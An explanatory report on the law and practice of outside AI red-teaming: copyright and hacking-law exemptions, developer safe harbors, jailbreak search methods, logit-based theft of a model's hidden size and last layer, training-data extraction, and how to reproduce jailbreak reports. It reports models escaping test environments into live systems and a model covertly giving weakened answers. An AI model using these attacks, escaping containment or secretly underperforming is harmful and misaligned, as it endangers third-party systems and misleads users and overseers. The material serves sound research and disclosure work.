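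The Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress adopted its recommendations in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers. A company that runs a closed service can ban an account, alter the model or withhold information even if copyright law permits the research. The Office cited Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

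The Copyright Office also doubted that the researchers were bypassing anything in the legal sense. Logging in with valid details does not bypass a login system, even if the user opened the account after a ban. Pausing between requests to stay under a rate limit is closer to obeying the limit than evading it. The Office did not think safeguards worked as locks on a copyrighted work, because a model processes a jailbreak prompt like any other and an almost endless variety of prompts gets past the filters. It took a similar view of fine-tuning that weakens safety training. It also thought an exemption could do harm by implying that research without one was illegal.

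The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the Copyright Office, agreed with it about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about jailbreaks and supported an exemption.

The Office's argument about cause is persuasive, because nobody had shown it a case of a developer using section 1201 to threaten a researcher over a jailbreak, and an exemption would not have reopened Southen's accounts. The refusal was partly good news for the researcher in the example, since the Office thinks jailbreak prompts probably fall outside section 1201. A court could still disagree, and other techniques carry more risk. Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

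For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reexamine, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. In 2024 the Office had invited AI researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering them.

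### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no specific defence for good-faith security research. In 2026 members of the House of Lords from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would only require the government to report within 12 months on whether researchers need such a defence. By early September the committee examining the bill had held two sittings without reaching the amendment, according to *Policy Pulse*.

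EU countries write their own criminal laws on hacking, so protection for researchers varies. Latvia published a draft in July 2026 that would legally permit researchers to probe the systems of essential and important service providers and of critical infrastructure operators. *Policy Pulse* described the draft as protecting "outcomes, not intent". Under the draft, researchers could access only the data they needed to find a vulnerability.

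A permission written into law has an advantage over the American policy on prosecutions, because prosecutors cannot withdraw the permission. But Latvia's version would help the researcher in the example only if the chatbot's developer were one of the regulated organisations. It would also do little for research on bias or harmful advice, because it deals with security.

### Tests that could produce child sexual abuse material

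Hacking laws depend on permission, so a company can remove much of the legal risk by authorising a test. But child sexual abuse material can itself be illegal, and no developer can authorise a researcher to create or keep it.

This makes some tests impossible to run without legal risk. If a researcher tests an image generator by asking it for such material and the safeguards fail, the researcher has found a serious flaw but may also have committed a crime. Longpre and colleagues warned that knowingly asking a model for certain kinds of content can be illegal in some places, even for red-teaming, particularly with image and video generators.

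The 2022 policy on good-faith research offers no defence to a researcher who generates synthetic child abuse material, because the policy concerns charges under the CFAA. An exemption from section 1201 would not have helped either, although its supporters gave this material as an example of what researchers should be able to test for. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for red-teaming that might generate illegal content. They thought a reliable guarantee of protection might require legislation. Without that guarantee, an outside researcher who suspects that a model can produce child abuse material should not try to confirm it by generating any.

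### What developers promise

Many developers offer a safe harbor for conventional security research. The researcher in the example needs to know whether a jailbreak counts as security research and who decides.

Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, CyberScoop reported. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so it does not protect researchers who jailbreak them. Its other clauses would also be poorly suited to jailbreaks. For example, researchers may take only the steps "minimally required to reasonably prove that such potential vulnerability exists". That limit makes sense for a server bug, which one demonstration can prove, but measuring how often a jailbreak works takes many attempts.

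The policy also bars researchers from telling any third party about a vulnerability without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But if the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, the researcher would have to wait before warning the competitor, which is also a third party.

IBM (2025) protects "good-faith testing or investigation of a security flaw or vulnerability". A jailbreak that makes a model leak private data would probably fit this definition, while one that brings out racial bias might not. IBM's wording closely follows the Justice Department's, which requires research to be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM adds harm to IBM, so a publication that embarrasses the company could arguably fail the test.

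The code-hosting company GitHub promises not to sue researchers, seek criminal charges or alert the police if they break its bounty policy by accident or in good faith. The promise applies only to research within the bounty programme, so it would not cover the example. Unlike many policies, GitHub's also deals with reports that concern another company's product. GitHub passes on the substance of such a report only after the other company has promised not to take legal action against the researcher.

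OpenAI moved furthest towards covering jailbreaks in 2024, when it read a draft by Longpre and colleagues and added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor. The example might fall under the first phrase, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

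### Proposals for a broader safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments that would cover research into every kind of behaviour a usage policy forbids, including bias and harmful advice. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The developer treats their work as authorised under the CFAA, makes no DMCA claim and waives any terms that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues, the developer makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

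Under the technical safe harbor, which covers account bans, the developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, to offer an appeal and to restore accounts it suspended by mistake. It also promises not to limit research on the grounds that the results may be against its interests.

In return, researchers agree to report vulnerabilities promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid harming users or disrupting systems. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta were the sole judges under their policies at the time.

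In 2025, 34 authors took up the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They worried that developers could read common bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" broadly enough to cover ordinary safety tests. According to Longpre and Appel, they asked developers to take no legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the rules of engagement. They also wanted outsiders to be able to report flaws anonymously. Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, said the paper called for requiring providers to offer safe harbors. People from Google and Microsoft helped write it, but this did not commit either company to the proposals.

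HackerOne turned part of this into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 20 January. It covers attempts to bypass safeguards and tests for unintended outputs, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work, as Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reported. HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith and not to remove protection retroactively.

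Companies must opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, whereas its older one for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopters display a badge on their programme page. Help Net Security's report on the launch named no adopters. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 did not follow HackerOne's advice on judging good faith. CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over their own research programmes. Neither company responded to its request for comment.

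If the chatbot's developer adopted HackerOne's text, the researcher in the example would have much better protection against a lawsuit. The researcher would still need to check which systems the programme includes, because adopting the text does not change the programme's scope. A company's promise cannot bind prosecutors. It also applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, and a chatbot in one company's product may run on another company's model. The developer could still close the researcher's account for unrelated reasons, and only the technical safe harbor deals directly with mistaken bans.

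### The developers' case against broad protection

Developers can reasonably object that attackers would pose as researchers, since a company cannot tell from a jailbreak prompt why someone sent it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the main difficulty with their technical safe harbor was telling the two apart without notable costs to developers.

The objection is weaker against a promise not to sue. A court can examine what the person did afterwards, including whether they reported the flaw and kept it confidential. An extortionist would fail that test, and the Justice Department has warned that calling something research is not a "free pass" for bad faith. Bans are harder to postpone, because waiting for proof of bad intent may let an attacker continue for days, though banning on suspicion will sometimes remove a researcher.

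Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers and give them access through the institution's own API keys. The developer could trace any misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Developers would have less control over who gets access, but they could still choose to work with only a few friendly institutions. The arrangement would also do little for researchers without an institution. The vetted cybersecurity programmes have a similar weakness: in September 2026, *Policy Pulse* criticised OpenAI and Google for not publishing their criteria for access.

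Tests can also harm people outside the agreement. In July 2026, Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to live systems at three organisations, *Policy Pulse* reported. Anthropic could not have waived those organisations' legal rights. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, and now requires outsiders who test such models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened environment with no internet access by default. A safe harbor could include the same condition, since Longpre and colleagues already require researchers to avoid disrupting systems.

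## How vulnerabilities in models are found

Researchers find most jailbreaks by trying many prompts, which may be written by a person, a program or another AI model. They find a few vulnerabilities by studying how language models work and calculating what information the outputs must reveal.

### People, programs and trained attackers

Searching for vulnerabilities by hand mainly takes skilled time, and the only access it requires is a chat window or an API account. The tester makes a request, studies the refusal and tries again with different wording or a different pretext. Schwarz (2025), an independent researcher, did this systematically in *Unvalidated Trust*. Between 20 August and 10 September 2025, Schwarz tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model through their APIs, along with a small open-weight model on a local computer, and identified 41 recurring patterns of risk. Each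 trial began in a fresh session so that earlier messages could not affect the answer. Schwarz also fixed the scoring rules in advance, for example counting how often a model declined the task.

A program can vary prompts much faster than a person can, and it still needs only the model's replies. The simplest programs change a prompt at random until a version works. Others have a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) cites one of these that often succeeded within 20 queries. Queries are the main expense, so the number of attempts needed is a common measure of how well a model resists.

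In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues randomly varied their prompts to make models recite books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). For the first Harry Potter book, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 after 5,179, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. Success was easy to measure because a program could compare each reply with the book. Dangerous advice has no such reference text, so a person or another model has to judge whether the answer would be useful.

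A researcher can also search for attack prompts on an open-weight model and then try them on a closed one, as in the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 that Casper and colleagues described. The search mainly requires computing time, on hardware that can run the open model. The closed model's developer sees only the final attempts. Researchers measure success by the share of prompts that also work on the closed model.

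Researchers can also use an open model to choose what to test on closed ones. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier research had shown were memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. This was only a rough guide, since most of their attempts on closed models recovered no more than 10% of a book.

The newest approach is to train a model to attack others. General-purpose models are unreliable attackers because of their safety training. In Owiredu-Ashley's early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 examples, which took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. The attacker needed only black-box access to its targets, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It had one conversation of up to ten rounds with each target about each of five forbidden tasks. The experiment took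 65 minutes on four processors.

The three target models also acted as judges. They scored every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete and usable help). A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two of them scored it 4 or higher. The attacker succeeded in 4 of the 15 conversations, twice against Claude and once against each of the others. Three of the four successes came in the first round, so later rounds added little.

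With only 15 conversations, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 50%. The attacker also refused to write an attack three times, always when the target was Gemini, which may have made Gemini look more resistant than it was. The tasks included writing a fake academic abstract, which is much milder than the requests that developers guard against most heavily. Safeguarded Claude models resisted the simple techniques in Fasano and colleagues' cyberattack tests, so resistance depends on the task as well as the model.

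### How outputs revealed a model's hidden size

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found a vulnerability through mathematics rather than clever prompting. FLARE-AI's sample report describes their attack.

A language model condenses a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, the hidden size, is often a few thousand. It gives a clue to the size of the whole model, which OpenAI and Google kept secret. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix of weights to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The model then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

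Suppose a toy model has a hidden size of 2 and knows only four words. Its hidden vector is (a, b), and its last layer gives "cat" the score a, "dog" the score b, "fish" the score a + b and "bird" the score 2a − b. Three prompts might produce these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
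| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is twice the first row plus the second. Any further row will also be a mixture of the first two, because each row depends on just two numbers. A table's rank is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 1 after one prompt and 2 after two, and it stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider adds, which shows that the model's hidden size is 2.

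The same reasoning works for a real model with a vocabulary of v tokens and a hidden size of d. Its last layer is a matrix W with v rows and d columns, and the scores for a hidden vector h are Wh. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors from n prompts, and Q the matrix whose columns are the corresponding scores. Then Q = WH. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of Q is at most d. It equals d if W has rank d and the prompts produce d independent hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues found this to be true in practice for larger models.

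Computers round their numbers, so a real row never matches a mixture of the others exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the scores. The contributions drop sharply after the last true direction. In tests on six models with published weights, the method found the hidden size to within 1 for five of them. It gave 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

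The calculation also recovers the last layer's weight matrix W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix G. For example, doubling every weight in the toy model's last layer and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged. More generally, (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh for any hidden vector h and any invertible G, so an outsider can learn WG but not G.

No commercial API that the team knew of returned the full list of scores. But OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it had a feature called logit bias, which lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Customers use it to keep certain words out of the output, for example. By combining the two features, Carlini and colleagues could work out every token's score relative to the others. They tested five OpenAI models:

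| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. Without that confirmation, the researchers would have had only their results on open models as evidence that the method was accurate. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, which is a small part of a model, and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. But the attack was the first to extract precise information of this kind from a deployed commercial language model.

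### Who was told, and what changed

Carlini and colleagues tested only models that OpenAI had given them permission to attack, then deleted the data. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the basic idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and several others that a variant of the attack might affect. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024.

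Both companies limited users' ability to request probabilities and use logit bias in the same query, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that having both features made it about ten times cheaper. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack.

The paper left out the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. This did not prevent a second team, which had discovered the same weakness independently, from publishing an estimate for another version of GPT-3.5. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected almost 6,000 outputs from that version in February 2024. The rank of these outputs suggested a hidden size of 4,600 to 4,650. They published a best guess of 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and corrupted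 outputs would push the estimate up.

The API changes left the mathematics behind the attack unchanged. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's API as offering logit bias and the probability of the most likely token. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and gave a probability only for the token the model output.

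Even under those limits, Ellis and colleagues estimated the hidden size of 32 open models with an average error of 23%, and got four exactly right. By also timing the replies, they estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights, with an average error of about 53% for models with at least three billion weights. They did not test any closed models. Finding the hidden size cost 12 to 190 times as much as it did with Carlini and colleagues' method. A typical attack needed about 400 billion tokens, or $400,000 at $1 per million. The restrictions have therefore done much of what developers wanted, by making the attack more expensive and less accurate.

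Hiding the probabilities while keeping logit bias is less effective. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that an outsider can recover a model's exact scores from only the tokens it outputs. Earlier attacks had recovered only the differences between scores. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model, with each of three common programs for running models. Chen and Gong also recovered the output layer of another small model, again with an ambiguity like G. They propose changing the order of the model's final calculations to prevent this leak. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes disturbing the scores so that attackers cannot estimate the rank accurately. Carlini and colleagues had warned that adding noise could make a model less useful.

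### Training data from ChatGPT

The discovery of the other well-known leak began by accident. On 11 July 2023, a researcher was working on an unrelated attack when a repetitive prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely, according to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. On 31 July the team found that long passages of the output also appeared in a public dataset. The prompt had disrupted ChatGPT's usual chat style, and the model was reproducing text from its training data.

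OpenAI does not publish its models' training data, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues needed another way to prove that a model's output came from it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched this text word for word. To set this threshold, they checked news articles written after one of the datasets was complete. Apart from quotations, no overlap with that dataset was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

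For $200 in queries, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages from ChatGPT, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They identified memorised text by matching outputs against public datasets, which took longer than the attack. Building the search index and running all the paper's comparisons took three weeks on a large server. OpenAI could have checked the passages against its own records. The team's count was also a minimum, because they could not identify memorised text that was missing from the public datasets. They estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte with a bigger budget, but this assumed that ChatGPT would behave like a much smaller open model.

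Safety training had hidden ChatGPT's memorised data without removing it, so standard tests detected very little. With the usual method, only 0.02% of its output matched public text, a lower rate than for a much less capable open model. A new attack raised the rate about 150-fold.

The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day embargo. The embargo kept only part of the finding secret. Several other people had discovered the strange behaviour by early August, and at least one had posted about it publicly, but they did not realise that the text was training data.

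OpenAI issued a patch, according to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*. The researchers wrote in their blog post that blocking a particular prompt is easy but does not stop the model from memorising data, which other prompts could still extract. As far as they knew, this exact attack did not work on any other commercial model they had tested.

Later research supports their distinction. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning a chat model to complete text can also undo its safety training and let attackers target particular data. But the original trick now extracts much less training data. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted off in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting tokens were copied training data.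 The paper also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could still be made to drift, while GPT-5-mini resisted, but did not test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked any data.

Ahmed and colleagues found that the models had still memorised a great deal of text from books. In their best run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. They informed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, but the method still worked on some of the systems they tested.

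### What researchers lose when developers remove a feature

The features that exposed OpenAI's hidden sizes also helped people check on developers. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the pattern of a model's scores works like a signature. If the scores change but the signature stays the same, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or part of the model. If the signature changes too, the last layer has changed, which suggests more extensive retraining. The same test can show whether a company is secretly selling access to someone else's open model.

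Researchers can also detect changes without working out the full signature. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent a model a very short prompt and compared the probabilities of the first token in its reply. In experiments on open models, this method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Checking an API every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two methods that use only text. Researchers cannot tell from the test whether the developer retrained the model or changed its hardware. Still, when a jailbreak stops working, they could use the test to check whether a change on the developer's side might be the reason.

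Chauvin and colleagues tried connections on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and only 23% of the working ones returned these probabilities. The models that returned them included GPT-4.1 and all the available xAI models. The probabilities can also reveal the numerical precision of a model's calculations. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues determined this from 20 probabilities returned by a single request, and found that OpenAI had moved from a more precise format in GPT-4 to a less precise one in GPT-4o.

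The lack of probabilities also limited Ahmed and colleagues. Earlier researchers had reproduced the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B with a search method that uses probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of the book from Claude without them, so withholding the probabilities did not protect it. But their result for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret. The model may have memorised little of the book after the first chapter, or it may have refused to continue, and the probabilities might have helped to show which.

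Besides protecting trade secrets, developers have reasons to hide this information because it can help competitors imitate a model and guide attackers searching for jailbreaks. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of openness outweighed the harms and saw no need for developers to change their APIs. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned words, which would preserve one of logit bias's main uses for customers but not its use in research. Developers could instead reserve the probabilities for vetted researchers, but outsiders would then need a company's permission to check whether it had quietly changed its model.

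## Reproducing a reported vulnerability

Developers usually try to reproduce a reported vulnerability before fixing it. With ordinary software, they can install the version named in the report and follow the same steps. But the same prompt to a hosted model may produce a harmful answer one day and a refusal the next. The refusal may mean the developer has fixed the flaw, but it can have other causes.

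### Why the same prompt gives different results

One reason a reported vulnerability may not reproduce is chance. A model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt may produce a forbidden answer in one run and a refusal in the next. Many APIs have a temperature setting, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If a tester doesn't record the temperature, others have to guess how much the results should vary.

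Whether staff can reproduce a flaw may also depend on which product the tester used. As Longpre and colleagues point out, people can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Each may add a different system prompt. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing claude.ai's system prompt, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Someone testing through the API, without that prompt, might therefore report a flaw that staff can't reproduce on claude.ai. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, which makes such mismatches easier to find.

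Developers also change products without renaming them. Early in 2026, Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool Claude Code, and developers complained that it had become worse, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 itself changed several times in its first month:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | What a tester would notice |
|---|---|---|
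| 9 June | Released Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with advanced AI development | Weaker answers on that topic, without notice |
| About 11 June | Began making those limits visible | A refusal, or an answer from Opus 4.8 |
| 12 June | Suspended the model after a US export-control order | No access |
| 1 July | Restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier | More blocked requests, including harmless debugging |

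Anthropic wrote that it also spent several weeks rewriting the rules of Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless requests. A biology prompt that failed in June could therefore work later, even if the model's weights had not changed.

Sometimes the old version is no longer available. By the time Ahmed and colleagues published their work on memorised books, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app, so anyone who tried the method there would have been testing a different model.

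### How many tries are enough

Suppose a jailbreak works in 5% of tries. Staff who try it ten times have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing only refusals, and they might then close a valid report.

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter that stops 99% of tries therefore has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 tries. If it stops 99.9%, the chance is about 10%.

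This matters for judging the classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks a technique that Amazon researchers had reported. A persistent attacker could still get past it, but Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help. Anthropic also monitors for misuse, so someone who makes hundreds of attempts risks being noticed.

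A run of failures is weaker evidence against a vulnerability than it looks. If 20 tries all fail, the highest true success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A jailbreak that works one time in eight could still go unnoticed in such a test. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

Small samples also make it hard to show that a vulnerability is reliable. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires a 50% success rate. If an attack succeeds in 12 of 20 tries, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 36% to 81%, so the true rate may be below 50%. With 16 successes, the interval is 56% to 94%, which is entirely above the threshold.

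The same problem affects tests of a fix. Suppose an attack works in 3 of 20 tries before an update and in none of 20 tries afterwards. If the update did nothing, three successes placed at random among the 40 tries would all come before the update about 12% of the time.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent, which often isn't true. If a classifier always blocks 99 of 100 wordings and always passes the other one, someone who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of getting through, not the 63% that independent tries would give, while someone who sends each wording once is certain to get through.

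Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, because the model reads the earlier messages. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, the conversations without a jailbreak mostly settled into refusals by rounds six to ten. But GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email in one round and complied in the next, after the attacker described the task as security training. Starting a fresh conversation for each attempt, as Schwarz did, prevents this, but an update during the test can still change the success rate.

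### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5's hidden limits applied to work such as building the infrastructure used to train large AI models. When Anthropic's system detected such a request, the model gave a worse answer and the user received no notice. Anthropic disclosed the limits in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

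A tester can count refusals, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like a limit of the model's ability. Researchers measuring how well Fable 5 could help with AI development would have underestimated the model and had no way to tell which poor answers to exclude.

Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take time to get right because users can probe them, so they must be robust. It said that it could target invisible ones more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. Anthropic called choosing invisible safeguards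 "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see what safeguards exist and why.

The apps now notify users when Opus 4.8 has answered instead. The API returns a refusal with a category, such as cybersecurity, biology or AI development. Researchers can then tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal and report a false positive against the right safeguard.

Attackers get the same information and can use it to guide an automated search for prompts that the classifier misses. To make this more expensive, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, according to its *Refusals and fallback*. The charge applies to biology, AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where Anthropic measures few false positives. Cybersecurity requests blocked before the model has written anything are free. Honest researchers who test the classifiers that carry a charge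 also pay, but they at least know that a safeguard caused the result.

### Proving which model answered

Even a visible fallback to another model can mislead testers. When Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, it recorded the change in a separate log, not in the answer, according to the *Batch* article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Testers had to search the logs to see which model had answered. API users got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

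How testers handle refusals can change a result substantially. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93%, ranking second, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. It fell to 56%, ranking 94th, when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures. Neither score measures what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

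Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, can record which model wrote each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refusal typically scores zero, so it looks like a genuine failure at the task. Testers can instead set Inspect to report a refusal as an error. Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API and is ignored when testers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. The same test can therefore produce an Opus answer through Anthropic's API and a refusal through a cloud service.

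If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 while it is streaming an answer, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, may finish the answer. The label at the start of the response still names Fable 5, but a later marker shows the switch. According to Anthropic, the API can also send later turns of that conversation straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour. A tester who checks only the first label or the first turn can therefore mistake Opus 4.8's output for Fable 5's.

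A dispute in June shows why this matters. Shortly after Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

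Screenshots can't settle that disagreement. They may omit the fallback notice, and Pliny's method used several AI agents, which makes it easier to mistake one model's output for another's. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in rejecting the claim, and outsiders couldn't inspect its server records. Complete API responses would have been better evidence, because they name the model that answered and list each attempt. A tester could still alter a saved response, so conclusive proof would require the developer to check it against its own records.

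### Deciding whether an answer counts

Anthropic also objected to Pliny's claim on the grounds that the genuine answers weren't dangerous. Testers who collect thousands of answers often use another language model to judge how dangerous they are. Owiredu-Ashley cites research showing that these judges can be biased by an answer's length or position and can favour their own output. Safety training may also make a judge score harmful answers too low, so it misses successful jailbreaks.

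Owiredu-Ashley therefore used three judge models and took the median score. All three gave the highest score in three of the four jailbreaks. That agreement is reassuring, but those cases were clear-cut, and models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. Each judge was also one of the models being attacked, so it sometimes scored its own answers. The judges were given only the latest reply, so they could miss harmful help spread over several replies.

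Judging errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose a jailbreak works in 10 of 1,000 tries. A judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures will report about 29 successes, of which 9 are real. A person who reads the flagged answers can remove most of the false positives. To find the missed success, they would also have to read a sample of the unflagged answers.

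### What a reproducible report contains

A developer needs enough detail to repeat the test under the same conditions:

- the model and exact version that answered, which may differ from the one the tester requested
- the access route (app, API, cloud service or another company's product) and the tester's location, since local laws can affect how the product behaves
- the settings, including the system prompt if known, temperature, reasoning mode, tools and fallback
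- the date and time of each try, with the request's identification number if there is one
- the exact prompts, any earlier messages and the unedited answers
- the number of tries and successes, and whether each try began in a fresh conversation
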